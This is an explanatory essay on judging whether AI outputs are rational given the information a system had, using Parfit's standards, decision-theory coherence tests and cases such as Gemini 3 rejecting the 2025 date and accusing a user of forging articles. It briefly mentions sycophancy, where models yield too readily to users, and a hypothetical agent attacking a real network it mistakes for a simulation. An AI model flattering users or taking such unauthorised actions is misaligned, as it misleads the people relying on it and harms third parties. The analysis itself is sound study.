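# Judging whether an AI system's outputs are rational given what it could take into account

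## What is being judged, and why a wrong answer need not be irrational

Whether an AI system's output is correct and whether it is rational are separate questions, though people often call a wrong output irrational and tend to assume that the system had good grounds for a right one. The output may be an answer, a forecast, a command to another program or a driving manoeuvre. It is correct if it is true, or if it was in fact the best thing to do, whatever the system could take into account. It is rational if it fits the considerations by which an assessor should judge it, and those considerations may have supported a wrong output. A doctor who prescribes the usual drug to a patient with an allergy that no test could have revealed harms the patient but has not acted foolishly. Philosophers, decision theorists and courts have long dealt with such cases involving people. They are harder to judge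 with language models, the programs behind chatbots, because it is less clear what a model could take into account, or even which thing one is judging.

### How a language model produces an output

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of small connected processing units. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets its strength. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that during training, an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes, so that its performance improves. Everything the model has learned is stored in these weights.

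The first stage, pre-training, consists largely of predicting text. Developers cut an enormous body of writing into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model assigns a probability to each token that might come next. The quantity that training pushes up, as van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) write it in their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, is

L = Σ log P(u_i | u_{i−k}, …, u_{i−1}; Θ)

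where u_i is the token at position i, the k tokens before it are what the model can use, and Θ stands for the weights. A model does well on this measure when it gives high probability to the words that people actually wrote. Truth does not appear in the formula, although predicting well often takes a good deal of knowledge about the world. Later stages change the weights further. Developers reward outputs that people prefer or, in mathematics and programming, outputs that a checking program can verify.

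A user's request goes into the context window, which holds the text and other input the model can use while producing an output. The model computes probabilities for the next token. The software around it then picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The software usually picks by sampling, which is partly random but favors more probable tokens, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Rewording a prompt, or just reordering its words, can also change the answer.

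The model keeps nothing between calls. Van Duijn and colleagues describe it as a function without memory, f(p) → a, that maps a prompt p to an answer a. A chatbot seems to remember an earlier question because the software puts the previous conversation back into the context window at every turn.

Many models write a chain of thought, which is text that comes before the answer. Since each token becomes input for the next, the model can use this text as working space. A model can also write a tool call, such as a command to search the web or query a database. The harness, which is the code around the model, runs the command and places the result in the context window. An answer about tomorrow's weather may therefore depend on weights fixed in training a year ago, a search result from a second ago, and some chance in the choice of words.

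### What an assessor can judge

Suppose a railway company runs a chatbot on a model it rents from an AI developer. A passenger asks when the last train home leaves. The railway's staff have put a timetable into the context window, but it is the winter timetable, with no date on it, and the summer one took effect that morning. The chatbot answers 23:40. The last train leaves at 23:10, and the passenger spends the night at the station.

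The next day an engineer asks the chatbot the same question a hundred times. It answers 23:40 in 94 runs. In the other six it answers 23:10, because it mistakenly takes the time from the Sunday column, which happens to show the new time.

The passenger received an incorrect answer, but the only timetable in the context window supported it. The six correct answers had no such support. They came from misreading the timetable's columns, a fault that is visible across the outputs but not in the passenger's answer alone. Engineers sometimes suppress such slips by running a model several times and returning the majority answer. Here, that would remove the misreadings, including every correct answer.

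The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. The railway's system is unreliable on this question, however well its model handles the text it is given. Responsibility then falls on people at the railway, where staff left an old timetable in place and perhaps nobody connected an existing live departure feed. The model's developer had no part in either failure, though it may be responsible for the misread column.

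Even the spread of a model's answers can be read in more than one way. Pass@K, a common measure in testing, counts a problem as solved if at least one of a model's K attempts is correct. A model with a one-in-five chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten (1 − 0.8¹⁰). It looks weak if its user gets one attempt, but strong if the user gets ten and can recognise the right answer among them. Van Duijn and colleagues use a related distinction from linguistics between competence (an underlying capacity) and performance (its expression on one occasion). A model may fail a test because it cannot produce the required answer format, even though it gives the right answer a higher probability than the alternatives.

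Philosophers who ask which individual a user is talking to draw even finer distinctions. A single conversation can pass from one model to another, for instance when a service sends hard questions to a slower model. David Chalmers has proposed that the individual is the thread, the whole series of instances that handle the conversation in turn. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) argues instead that the individual is each model as it runs on that conversation, so the individual changes when the model does. This matters when an assessor accuses "the system" of contradicting itself, because the two statements may have come from different models.

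The right object to judge depends on the purpose. An engineer choosing between two models needs a judgment of the spread of outputs, but that judgment is of little use to a passenger who wants her hotel bill paid.

### Correct and rational

A weather forecast shows the four possible combinations. In each case the system predicts rain for tomorrow.

| | The prediction fits the information | The prediction does not fit the information |
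|---|---|---|
| **Correct** | Readings show a wet front approaching, and it rains. | Readings point to a dry day. The system predicts rain because the user mentioned an umbrella, and it rains. |
| **Incorrect** | Readings show a wet front approaching. The front breaks up overnight, and the day stays dry. | Readings point to a dry day. The system predicts rain because the user mentioned an umbrella, and the day stays dry. |

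The incorrect prediction in the left column was reasonable but unlucky. The correct prediction in the right column is more dangerous for anyone relying on the system, because scoring outputs against the facts does not distinguish it from the well-founded forecast. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023) note in their survey of the field, *(Ir)rationality in AI*, that researchers usually evaluate the results of reasoning and not the reasoning itself, partly because behaviour is easier to observe. That is sensible when the test cases resemble the cases in which people will use the system, but otherwise a system that reacts to umbrellas can pass the test and fail in use.

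Forecasts that state a probability are harder to place in the table. If a system gives rain an 80% chance and the day stays dry, the forecast was not false, since it allowed for a dry day. Judging the system's probabilities requires many such forecasts. Of a hundred days with an 80% forecast, about twenty should stay dry, and if all hundred turned out wet, the system probably gave rain too low a chance. Counting every dry day as an error would therefore rank that system above one whose probabilities were accurate.

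### Irrational and arational

In the table, a prediction that is not rational falls short of a standard. Something can also fail to be rational because no such standard applies to it. *Are language models rational?* (2024) uses the example of a toaster. A toaster that burns the bread is faulty, but it is arational rather than irrational, because it is not subject to the norms of rationality. A person who fails to live up to those norms is irrational. The paper's first question about language models is whether they have internal states of the right kind, such as beliefs. If they do, the next questions are whether norms of coherence apply to those states and, if so, whether the models live up to them.

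*How LLMs Might Think* (2026) shows why the difference between being irrational and being arational matters. It examines an argument that language models do not think because, if they did, they would be both rational and not rational. The paper objects that "not rational" can mean either irrational or arational. If models are irrational, they do think, because only a thinker can think badly. If they are arational, they might not think at all, like rocks, or they might think purely associatively, with one thought calling up another without supporting it. The paper concludes that models think associatively, assuming they have mental states.

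If this is right, we could not accuse the model of reasoning badly, but we could still do much of the assessment of its outputs. A printed timetable has no beliefs, yet we can ask whether it fits the information its compilers had. Similarly, we can ask whether a chatbot's answer fits the information behind it without deciding whether the model has beliefs or reasons.

### Russell and Norvig's rational agent

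Computer scientists have long used a definition that does the same. It comes from *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. They define an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it. They offer the notion as a tool for analysing systems, not as a way of dividing the world into agents and non-agents. In the second chapter, *Intelligent Agents*, Russell and Norvig (1995) make rationality depend on four things: the performance measure, which defines success; everything the agent has perceived so far; what it knows about the environment; and the actions it can perform. A rational agent takes the action with the highest expected performance, given what it has perceived and its built-in knowledge. In symbols, with e for the percepts, K for the built-in knowledge and U for the score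 on the performance measure, it chooses the action a that maximises E[U | e, K, a].

The important word is "expected". Russell and Norvig imagine a man who sees a friend across the Champs Elysées, finds no traffic nearby and starts to cross. A cargo door falls off an airliner at 33,000 feet and crushes him. He was not irrational, because he could not have foreseen the door. An omniscient agent would have stayed on the pavement, but omniscience is impossible, and a pedestrian with radar for falling doors would be more successful but no more rational. Their point is practical as well as a matter of fairness, because no engineer can build an agent to a specification that demands the action that turns out best.

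An agent can still be irrational under this definition because of what it failed to find out. If it crosses a busy road without looking, it does not perceive the truck that is about to hit it. Russell and Norvig argue that crossing blind is too risky given the information the agent does have, and that a rational agent would have looked first. Suppose, for illustration, that reaching the friend is worth 1, being hit is worth −10,000, and a truck is coming one time in a thousand. Crossing blind then has an expected value of 0.999 − 10, or about −9, compared with 0 for staying put. If looking first lowers the value by 0.1, looking and then crossing only when the road is clear has an expected value of about 0.9. The falling door, at a chance of one in a trillion, changes the expected value by only a hundred-millionth.

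They give the example of a clock that its owner carries from California to Australia. The clock then shows the wrong time, but they still count it as rational because it has no way to perceive the move. If the manufacturer had foreseen the trip and built in a mechanism to adjust the hands at the right moment, the clock would show the right time, but the intelligence would seem to belong to the manufacturer.

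If we apply the definition to a language model, the context window supplies the percepts, the weights hold the built-in knowledge, and the actions are the tokens and tool calls the model can produce. But what counts as perceived is much less clear than with a clock. If a user pastes in a 300-page contract and the decisive clause is on page 212, the clause is in the context window, but it is harder to say whether the model has perceived it in the sense the definition needs. The weights raise a similar difficulty, since a model may produce a fact in reply to one wording of a question and miss it in reply to another. The definition also sets no limit on how much an agent must think before it acts.

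Whether behaviour is rational also depends on the performance measure. Russell and Norvig want outside observers to set it, because an agent that graded itself could succeed by deceiving itself. In the later edition of *Intelligent Agents*, a robot vacuum cleaner works in a world of two squares. It sucks up dirt if its square is dirty and otherwise moves to the other square. The measure awards a point for each clean square at each of 1,000 steps, and clean squares stay clean. If both squares start dirty and points are counted after each action, the robot earns 1,998, and no other design could be expected to do better. If every movement also loses a point, the same behaviour is irrational, because the robot keeps moving between two clean squares and ends with 1,000 points, while a robot that stops once both are clean ends with 1,997.

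A language model could be judged by several measures. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi hold that such models appear irrational because people evaluate them by metrics that differ from their training goals, not because the models fail at those goals. They have a point, since a model that repeats a popular error is predicting text accurately if most of its training texts repeat that error. But accurate prediction doesn't make the error a good answer. *Intelligent Agents* advises designers to base the measure on what they actually want in the environment. The railway's passenger wanted to catch a train, so an assessor who judges the chatbot on her behalf should use that as the measure, whatever the developer rewarded in training.

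## Judging by the facts, by the evidence or by the system's beliefs

An assessor who has chosen a performance measure must still decide what information to use in applying it. The railway's chatbot should have said the last train left at 23:10 if judged by the timetable in force that day, but at 23:40 if judged by the timetable in its context window. If it had misread a row and believed the train left at 22:50, it should have answered 22:50 if judged by its beliefs.

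The moral philosopher Derek Parfit gave these three standards their usual names. *Not Knowing Everything That Matters*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, sets out his definitions, which concern wrong acts. An act is wrong in the fact-relative sense when it would be wrong, in the ordinary sense of the word, if the agent knew all the morally relevant facts. It is wrong in the belief-relative sense when it would be wrong if the agent's beliefs about those facts were true. It is wrong in the evidence-relative sense when it would be wrong if the agent believed what the available evidence gives decisive reasons to believe, and those beliefs were true.

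We can restate the standards for any output that has a performance measure. Let U(a, w) be the score of output a when the world is in state w.

- **Fact-relative:** the best output has the highest U(a, w*), where w* is the actual state of the world.
- **Evidence-relative:** the best output has the highest Σ P(w) U(a, w), where P(w) is the probability of each state on the available information.
- **Belief-relative:** the best output has the highest Σ B(w) U(a, w), where B(w) is the probability the system itself gives to each state.

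Parfit writes of beliefs being true, but the formulas also cover a system that is unsure, such as one that considers two states equally likely. Russell and Norvig's rational agent follows the evidence-relative rule, where the information is the agent's percepts and built-in knowledge.

### Ten miners and three drugs

In one of Parfit's examples, the right choice depends on which standard is used. Ten miners are trapped underground, all in shaft A or all in shaft B, and floodwater is rising. A rescuer has no evidence about which shaft they are in and only enough sandbags to block one. Blocking the miners' shaft saves all ten, while blocking the other sends all the water into theirs and drowns them. If the rescuer blocks neither, the water divides between the shafts and one miner drowns.

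| Action | Saved if the miners are in A | Saved if they are in B | Expected number saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Block B | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Block neither | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Suppose the miners are in fact in A. The rescuer should block A if we judge by the facts, but neither if we judge by the evidence. Now suppose she dreamt that they are in B and is certain of it. If we judge by her beliefs, she should block B, which would kill all ten.

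The evidence-relative answer changes with the evidence. If p is the probability that the miners are in A, blocking A saves 10p of them on average. When p is above 0.9, that is more than the nine saved by blocking neither shaft. If a phone call from the mine raised p to 0.95, blocking A would be the better choice, since it would save 9.5 miners on average.

Frank Jackson published a medical case with the same structure in 1991, and Kiesewetter (2011), in *“Ought” and the Perspective of the Agent*, builds much of his argument on it. Jill, a doctor, has a patient with a minor skin complaint and three drugs to choose from. Drug A will very probably relieve the complaint without curing it. Of drugs B and C, one is a complete cure and the other is fatal, but Jill cannot tell which is which. If a cure is worth 1, relief 0.8 and death −1,000 (numbers chosen for illustration), the expected value is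 about 0.8 for drug A and −499.5 for each of B and C. Jill should clearly give A, even though she knows that it is not the best drug.

Kiesewetter points out that not every rule based on Jill's evidence gets this right. A rule of picking the option most likely to be best would have Jill choose B or C, because A has no chance of being best. A test that gives points only for right answers rewards a language model for following that rule, because the model can never earn a point by saying "I don't know". Some tests correct for this, such as AA-Omniscience, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score yet on this test, with 53% of its answers right. But when it did not give the right answer, it gave a wrong one 88% of the time and declined to answer the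 rest of the time. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller model, gave a wrong answer in 26% of such cases.

### Does "ought" depend on what the agent could know?

Objectivists, among them G. E. Moore and Judith Jarvis Thomson, hold that what we ought to do depends on the facts, regardless of what we know. Perspectivists hold that it depends on our evidence or beliefs. *Perspectivism and the Argument from Guidance* argues that someone deciding what to do asks one question, "What ought I to do?", and that the two sides disagree about what settles it rather than merely using "ought" differently.

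One argument for objectivism starts from advice. A colleague who knows that C is the cure walks into Jill's office.

1. When Jill asks what she ought to do, her colleague tries to answer the same question she has been asking herself.
2. "You ought to give C" is a correct answer to it.
3. Relative to the evidence Jill had when she asked, she ought to give A.
4. So the correct answer does not depend on the evidence she had.

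The other argument starts from the search for information. Before a hard decision we look things up, and we think we are finding out what we ought to do. If what we ought to do depended on the evidence we happened to have, looking things up would only replace one correct answer with another. Jill could get an equally correct answer by staying ignorant, or even by burning her medical journals. The objectivist finds this absurd and concludes that the facts determined the answer from the start.

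Perspectivists have replied in several ways. Michael Zimmerman ties obligation to the agent's present evidence, so the colleague's news changes what Jill ought to do. But then "You ought to give C" seems to have been false when the colleague said it. Errol Lord argues that a fact can oblige Jill only if she is able to act for the reason it provides. While she has no way of knowing that C is the cure, she might give it by luck, but she cannot give it because it is the cure. Lord's reply addresses the third step of the argument from advice by explaining why A was the right answer before the colleague came in.

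Kiesewetter objects to the step from 3 to 4. He argues that what Jill ought to do depends on the evidence she has when she acts, which will by then include her colleague's advice. The advice is therefore literally true, partly because giving it changes her evidence. If Jill can't hear the colleague, she ought to give A, and Kiesewetter thinks the colleague should agree, however much he regrets it. If she hears him but distrusts him without good reason, she ought to give C, because his word is evidence that she is failing to use. If she has good reason to distrust him, she ought to give A.

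To account for the search for information, he adds that tomorrow's decision depends on the evidence Jill would have tomorrow if she searched as she ought to from now on. Suppose that, given everything she knows, she ought to spend the evening in the library. She goes and finds nothing, while a former colleague she had no reason to call has just made the relevant discovery. That discovery does not count against her, but an answer in the library would have if she had gone home instead. This does not start a regress, because whether she ought to search now depends only on the evidence she has now.

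Kiesewetter concedes that this does not explain why a colleague who volunteers information is helping Jill with her question, since she could have reached a true answer without him. He explains that people who deliberate also care about the outcome, here the patient's health, and better information serves that. This partly agrees with the objectivist, because whether Jill achieves her aim depends on the facts. But on Kiesewetter's view, the facts still do not determine what she ought to do. He compares her case to that of a coin that has landed out of sight. We want to believe the truth about it, but we ought not to believe that it landed heads, even if it did.

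Perspectivists use Jackson's case to argue against objectivism. Objectivists usually say that Jill ought to give the drug that in fact cures, and that we would merely blame her for trying to. Kiesewetter objects that this leaves her without guidance. It may even misguide her, because she knows that giving A is not what she objectively ought to do, and a rational person intends to do what she believes she ought to do. Philip Fox argues more briefly that objectivism is false because a theory of what we ought to do must at least sometimes be able to guide action correctly, and an objectivist theory never can. His second premise is a strong claim, and objectivists will reply that a doctor who knows all the relevant facts is guided by them.

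Perspectivists have the better argument about how to judge the choices a system makes under uncertainty. Training a medical model to meet the objectivist standard would teach it to gamble with B and C. But someone looking back on an output is not in Jill's position and does not have to settle on one sense of "ought". Parfit advised using "wrong" in all these senses, because people who use only some of them may disagree for no reason.

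### Absurd beliefs

The rescuer's dream already shows a defect in the belief-relative standard. If an agent's beliefs settle what it ought to do, Kiesewetter observes, it can escape an obligation by not believing an inconvenient truth for which it has overwhelming evidence. The standard is therefore more lenient the worse a system is at forming beliefs. For example, a system that ignored every report of a closed bridge could not be criticized for sending drivers onto it.

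The standard still helps engineers find the source of a fault. If a route was sensible given what the system took to be true, they should look at why it took the bridge to be open. If the system had registered the closure and sent drivers there anyway, they should look at how it chooses routes.

### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

In November 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Gemini 3 through early access and told it that the year was 2025. The model would not accept this. Its training data ran only through 2024, according to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*. In the account that Mowshowitz reproduces, Karpathy then showed it articles and images from 2025. It replied that they were all fakes, accused him of making them with generative AI, and cited small details in real search thumbnails as evidence. Karpathy eventually noticed that he had not switched on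 the search tool. Once he turned it on, the model searched the web and conceded that he was right. He also suspected that he had an earlier version with an outdated system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places in the context window.

Every denial was wrong when judged by the facts. If we take the model's replies at face value, it believed the articles were dated in a future year, so treating them as forgeries made sense given its beliefs. The denials are harder to judge by the evidence, and the verdict changes over the course of the conversation.

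Before Karpathy showed the model anything, it had its weights and perhaps a system prompt. The weights alone were evidence against the year being 2024. People start using a model only after its training ends and keep using it for months or years, so a model with data through 2024 is almost always answering in 2025 or later. Without a date in the prompt, the reasonable answer was that the year was probably 2025 or later and that the model could not check.

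A rough calculation shows how much the articles should have raised the model's confidence. Suppose it starts out 95% confident that the year is later than 2024, which is odds of 19 to 1. Suppose also that a user in 2025 whose chatbot disputes the date has a 50% chance of showing it real articles, while a user still in 2024 has a 1% chance of forging a set. The articles are then 50 times more likely if the year is later than 2024, so the odds rise to 950 to 1, or about 99.9%. Even a model that had unreasonably started at 5% would end at about 72%. Everything Karpathy showed the model counts as one piece of evidence here, because a determined forger could have faked all of it.

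The system prompt may have given a stale date. Suppose it gave one in 2024, and that such dates are right 99 times in 100. The odds of a later year then fall from 19 to 1 to roughly 1 to 5, and doubting the user's first remark is reasonable. The articles raise the odds to about 10 to 1. But if a quarter of users in that position would fake the articles, the odds end at roughly 2 to 5 and doubt remains reasonable. Even then, the evidence did not justify the model's certainty that genuine Wikipedia entries were fake. On these figures, disbelief became unreasonable once the articles arrived, unless the prompt gave a stale date and forgery was common, in which case it became unreasonable only with the search.

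Stale prompts do not explain the reports that followed, because those prompts included the correct date. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Alice Blair, who had Gemini 3 edit her newsletter on recent AI news. Its chain of thought treated the newsletter as fiction and the date in the system prompt, November 18, 2025, as part of the scenario. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* describes the same behavior in February 2026, with search switched on. Asked who led the Department of War, the model correctly named Pete Hegseth, but its chain of thought described the news reports it had found as a sign of satire or an alternate reality. The available information was consistent, and the model's answer fitted it, but its chain of thought did not.

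Google's previous model behaved similarly. In the developer-forum thread *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, users report that the model gave the right date in Google's consumer app and the wrong one in AI Studio, Google's site for developers. One commenter attributed the difference to the app's tools, which can look up the date. Another showed the model a security camera picture, and it disputed the year. He played along until it accepted that he was sending information from the future, which it did more readily than it accepted that its data might be a year old.

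### What models take the date to be

Judging Gemini by its beliefs assumes that it had a settled belief about the year. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption on smaller models whose weights are public. The researchers asked models directly for the current year. They also had models continue phrases such as "In 1960 there" and recorded the first year at which present and future verbs became more likely than past ones. After the first stage of training on example conversations, the two methods gave similar years. Then the researchers put a different current year in the system prompt. A model trained to use such prompts stated the new year exactly for 94.6% of 351 target years, but its verbs shifted to match for only 1.7%. In nine other models, the verbs matched for 0.3% to 53.3% of the target years.

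A model can therefore state one year while using verbs that fit another. A habit of verb use may be too little to count as a belief, and the experiment did not include Gemini 3. Still, the result suggests that the belief-relative standard has a second problem besides excusing absurd beliefs, because a system may have no single belief by which to judge its outputs.

Models' claims about where their knowledge ends are also unreliable. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) compared the quarters that models claimed to know about with the quarters on which they answered factual questions better than chance. For GPT-5, both ended in the third quarter of 2024, the cutoff its developer states. Llama-3.3-70B fell to chance after the second quarter of 2021 but claimed knowledge of seven more quarters. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model may also know of events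 up to a few months after its developer's stated cutoff. An assessor therefore has to test what information a model had. *LLMLagBench* (2025) does this with 1,713 questions about events that nobody could have answered accurately before news media reported them. The point where accuracy drops marks the end of the training data.

### News that a model cannot confirm

The year is an easy case because the passage of time is certain, but particular events are harder. On January 3, 2026, the United States captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Hours later, *Wired* asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT replied that it had not happened, and Perplexity, an AI search service, suggested that the user had seen misinformation. Marcus notes in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Google's chatbot got it right.

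*Wired* called the errors expected behaviour because the version of ChatGPT it used had a training cutoff of September 2024. *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026) disagrees. It reports that ChatGPT searched and answered the same question correctly on January 5, by which time its developer could hardly have retrained it. The article blames the error on a failure to search and calls it a product defect in a service that advertises live search. This is Kiesewetter's point about the library, if an unused search tool counts as part of the available information.

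ChatGPT's denial was unreasonable even judged by its training data alone. Data that end in September 2024 contain no report of a raid in January 2026 whether or not it took place, so the lack of a report is no evidence either way. ChatGPT could otherwise only weigh the low probability of such a raid in general against the fact that somebody was asking about one. That justified saying "I have no record of this and it would be surprising", but not a flat denial.

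Sometimes a model can reasonably reject a claim about events after its cutoff. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) had GPT-4o-mini assess 800 false claims about eight such events and give its basis for each verdict. The model reported having no reliable basis for only 17% of the claims about the 2024 World Economic Forum, because many of them, such as one about implanted microchips, recycled older conspiracy stories that general knowledge refutes. For the Paris Olympics and three other events, the share was between 55% and 63%. These self-reports may be wrong, but an assessor is right to distinguish claims that general knowledge refutes, where a confident "false" is reasonable, from claims the model has no reliable basis to judge, where it is correct only by luck, as it would be for most claims about those four events.

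A model can also wrongly disbelieve a claim that it needs no recent information to assess. *Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos with Multimodal Content* (2026) found that a model judging news videos by their content alone was too suspicious of unusual but genuine events. It marked one genuine video as fake partly because it treated February 29, 2024 as a nonexistent date, although the rule for leap years is in any training set and 2024 is divisible by four.

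In many cases it would be enough for the model to briefly state its knowledge cutoff. *CANDY* (2025), a benchmark for checking Chinese-language claims, found that models acknowledged their cutoff less than 30% of the time on average, though one model, Yi-large, did so more than 95% of the time. So a language model can give the reasonable response, at least when its developers have trained it to.

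### Which standard for which purpose

An editor deciding whether to print a chatbot's answer needs the fact-relative standard. The Hegseth answer passes despite the odd reasoning that preceded it, and the Maduro denial fails regardless of the model's training cutoff. The editor has to check the facts independently, because the model's evidence and beliefs can't guarantee that the answer is true.

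Evaluators should judge a system by the evidence-relative standard, because it will later face cases that nobody has checked. They also need more than one kind of test, since a model that accepted every article a user showed it would have been right about Karpathy's articles but would also believe a hoax. A fair appraisal would mix genuine articles with forged ones, vary whether the prompt gives a date and whether search is on, and check that the model's confidence rises and falls with the strength of its evidence.

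A system's beliefs matter most when we are deciding whether to excuse an error. If Gemini took Blair's newsletter for fiction, leaving a factual mistake in it would not show indifference to the truth. But a belief excuses an error only to the extent that the system had good grounds for it, and here the correct date was in the system prompt. The same condition should apply to an AI agent in a security test that attacks a real network because it mistakes the network for a simulation.

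## Coherence: testing a system's judgements against one another

The verdicts on Gemini depended on estimates of what information the model had, and judging it by its beliefs assumed it had a settled belief about the year. An assessor can avoid both difficulties by comparing a system's outputs only with one another. Suppose a forecasting system gives a 60% chance of rain tomorrow but, when asked, a 50% chance of a dry day. These add up to 110%, so at least one is wrong, and we know this without checking the weather, the training data or the context window. Decision theorists call this kind of consistency coherence and have stated its rules precisely.

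### Rules for choices

The best-known rules for choices are the axioms John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s. They apply to lotteries, which are options that give each possible outcome a known chance.

- Completeness requires that, for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity requires that an agent who prefers L to M and M to N also prefers L to N.
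- Continuity requires that, if the agent prefers L to M and M to N, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good to it as M.
- Independence requires that an agent who prefers L to M still does so after we mix the same chance of a third lottery into both.

An agent that satisfies all four axioms acts as if it had given each outcome a number, its utility, and always chose the lottery with the highest expected utility. Any agent that chooses in this way also satisfies the axioms.

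An agent that violates transitivity can lose money without limit, through what economists call a money pump. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each strongly enough to pay $1 for the exchange. It starts with A, pays $1 to swap it for C, another $1 to swap C for B, and another $1 to swap B for A. It has A again but is $3 poorer, and the trader can repeat the cycle.

Independence is more controversial, because sensible people violate it. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky reported in 1979 that most people preferred 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain to an 80% chance of 4,000. Most also preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. Anyone who had both preferences violated independence, because the second choice is the first with a 75% chance of nothing mixed into both options.

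### A Dutch book

Probabilities are coherent if they obey the rules of probability. For example, the chances of rain and of no rain must add up to 1. A Dutch book is a combination of bets that loses money whatever happens. Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of probabilities is coherent exactly when nobody can construct a Dutch book against it.

The forecasting system's probabilities add up to 1.1. Suppose it will trade at the prices they imply, so that it pays $60 for a ticket worth $100 if it rains and $50 for one worth $100 if it stays dry. A bettor sells it both tickets for $110. Exactly one will pay out, so the bettor keeps $10 whatever the weather. If the probabilities had added up to 0.9, the bettor would have bought both tickets instead.

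In *Revealed Rationality* (2026), the economist Isaiah Andrews uses the size of the best Dutch book as a measure of incoherence:

L(p) = max_b min_ω Σ b_i (1_i(ω) − p_i), with Σ |b_i| ≤ 1

Here p_i is the system's probability for event i, and b_i is the bettor's stake on it, which is negative if the bettor sells. The term 1_i(ω) equals 1 if event i happens in state ω and 0 otherwise. The bettor picks the stakes that give the largest profit in the worst state. In the example, that profit is $10 on total stakes of $200, or 0.05. A coherent set of probabilities gives 0.

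### What tests of language models have found

Andrews proposes such measures for testing and training language models but does not run the tests himself. One advantage is that the theorems behind them hold in both directions. If nobody can construct a Dutch book against a model's answers, some coherent set of probabilities fits them all, so no further test of the same answers could show them to be incoherent. Another is that the assessor needs no answer key.

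Another of his tests looks for contradictions in shopping choices. Suppose a model has $10 to spend on apples and pears. When apples cost $1 and pears $2, it buys two apples and four pears. When the prices are reversed, it buys four apples and two pears. Each time it could have had the other basket for $8, so its choices imply that it prefers each basket to the other. Economists measure the size of such a contradiction by reducing the budgets in their calculations until the contradiction disappears. Here that happens once the budgets fall below 80% of their original size, so the model scores 0.8. A consistent shopper scores 1. Andrews reports that GPT-3.5 averaged more than 0.997 in a 2023 study by Chen and colleagues, better than people in comparable experiments. The study used only two goods and fairly few budgets. Andrews accepts that this was enough for the study's purposes, but thinks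 such tests may be more demanding with more goods and budgets.

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms directly. For completeness, they offered models the same two options in both orders, such as $100 today or $105 tomorrow, and counted a violation if the choice changed with the order. For transitivity, they asked about each pair from a set of three options. Some of these questions were moral, such as whether it is better to tell a lie that saves a life or to stay silent and let someone die. For continuity, they offered a choice between a certain $20 and a gamble that paid either $30 or $10, and raised the chance of $30 from 0 to 100% in five-point steps. A consistent agent should switch to the gamble once and not switch back. For independence, they mixed the same chance of $10 into both options and checked whether the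 preference reversed.

Models that wrote a chain of thought satisfied the axioms more often than models that answered at once, across different model families and sizes. Tak and colleagues conclude that there is no sound basis for economic uses of models that answer at once. But their prompts for continuity and independence told the models to maximise their money. A model can pass these tests by calculating expected values, so some of the improvement may reflect better arithmetic rather than steadier preferences.

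A choice can also look like a preference when the model's chain of thought reached a different answer. Tak and colleagues quote a chain of thought in which Qwen3-4B, a small model, considers whether it prefers $20 or $30. The text goes back and forth, then concludes that the answer should be "Indifferent" because a model cannot receive money. The model then answers $30, which a coherence test would record as an ordinary preference for more money.

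*Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests 20 models from 2022 to 2024 with questionnaires, puzzles and games. Only part of the benchmark concerns coherence. A model's score also depends on whether it says it enjoys hard thinking and on how often it betrays its partner in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where betrayal counts as rational.

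On the cognitive science tests, Zhou and colleagues also compared models trained to reason at length with similar models without that training. OpenAI's o1 scored higher than GPT-4o (0.77 against 0.68), but DeepSeek's R1 scored lower than its V3 (0.75 against 0.79). People averaged 0.58. Much of o1's advantage came from logical puzzles. On questions about the illusion of control, the tendency to think one can influence chance events, o1 scored 0 and GPT-4o scored 0.5.

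Extra reasoning thus seems to help most where a calculation settles the choice. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) describes the same pattern in choices between gambles, which were almost completely rational with a chain of thought and noisy without one. In *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment*, Qian and He (2026) tested models including GPT-5.5 and found that longer chains of thought helped, but with diminishing returns. However, they count every wrong answer to a mathematics problem as a failure of rationality, so their result is more about correctness than coherence. Andrews cites 2025 work by Paleka and colleagues, who checked whether forecasts of logically related events were consistent with one another and found substantial violations even in models that reasoned at length.

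A model's size may also affect its coherence. *Utility Engineering* (2025) had 23 models choose between pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes and found that larger models violated transitivity less often. Andrews calls the strength of this finding contested, because later stress tests by Ajayi and colleagues still found a good deal of incoherence.

### How far a user's disagreement should move a model

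Coherence also governs how a judgement should change. Suppose a model is 90% confident that the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes, and the user tells it that the answer is no. Language models often give in too easily in such exchanges, a fault that researchers call sycophancy. But the user's opinion is evidence, so the model should probably lose some confidence. Bayes' rule gives the amount:

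P(X | E) = P(E | X) P(X) / [P(E | X) P(X) + P(E | not X) P(not X)]

X is the claim that the answer is yes, and E is the user's disagreement. If the user is right about such questions 80% of the time, she will dispute a correct yes in 20% of cases and an incorrect yes in 80%. The model's confidence should fall from 90% to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or about 69%, and it should still answer yes.

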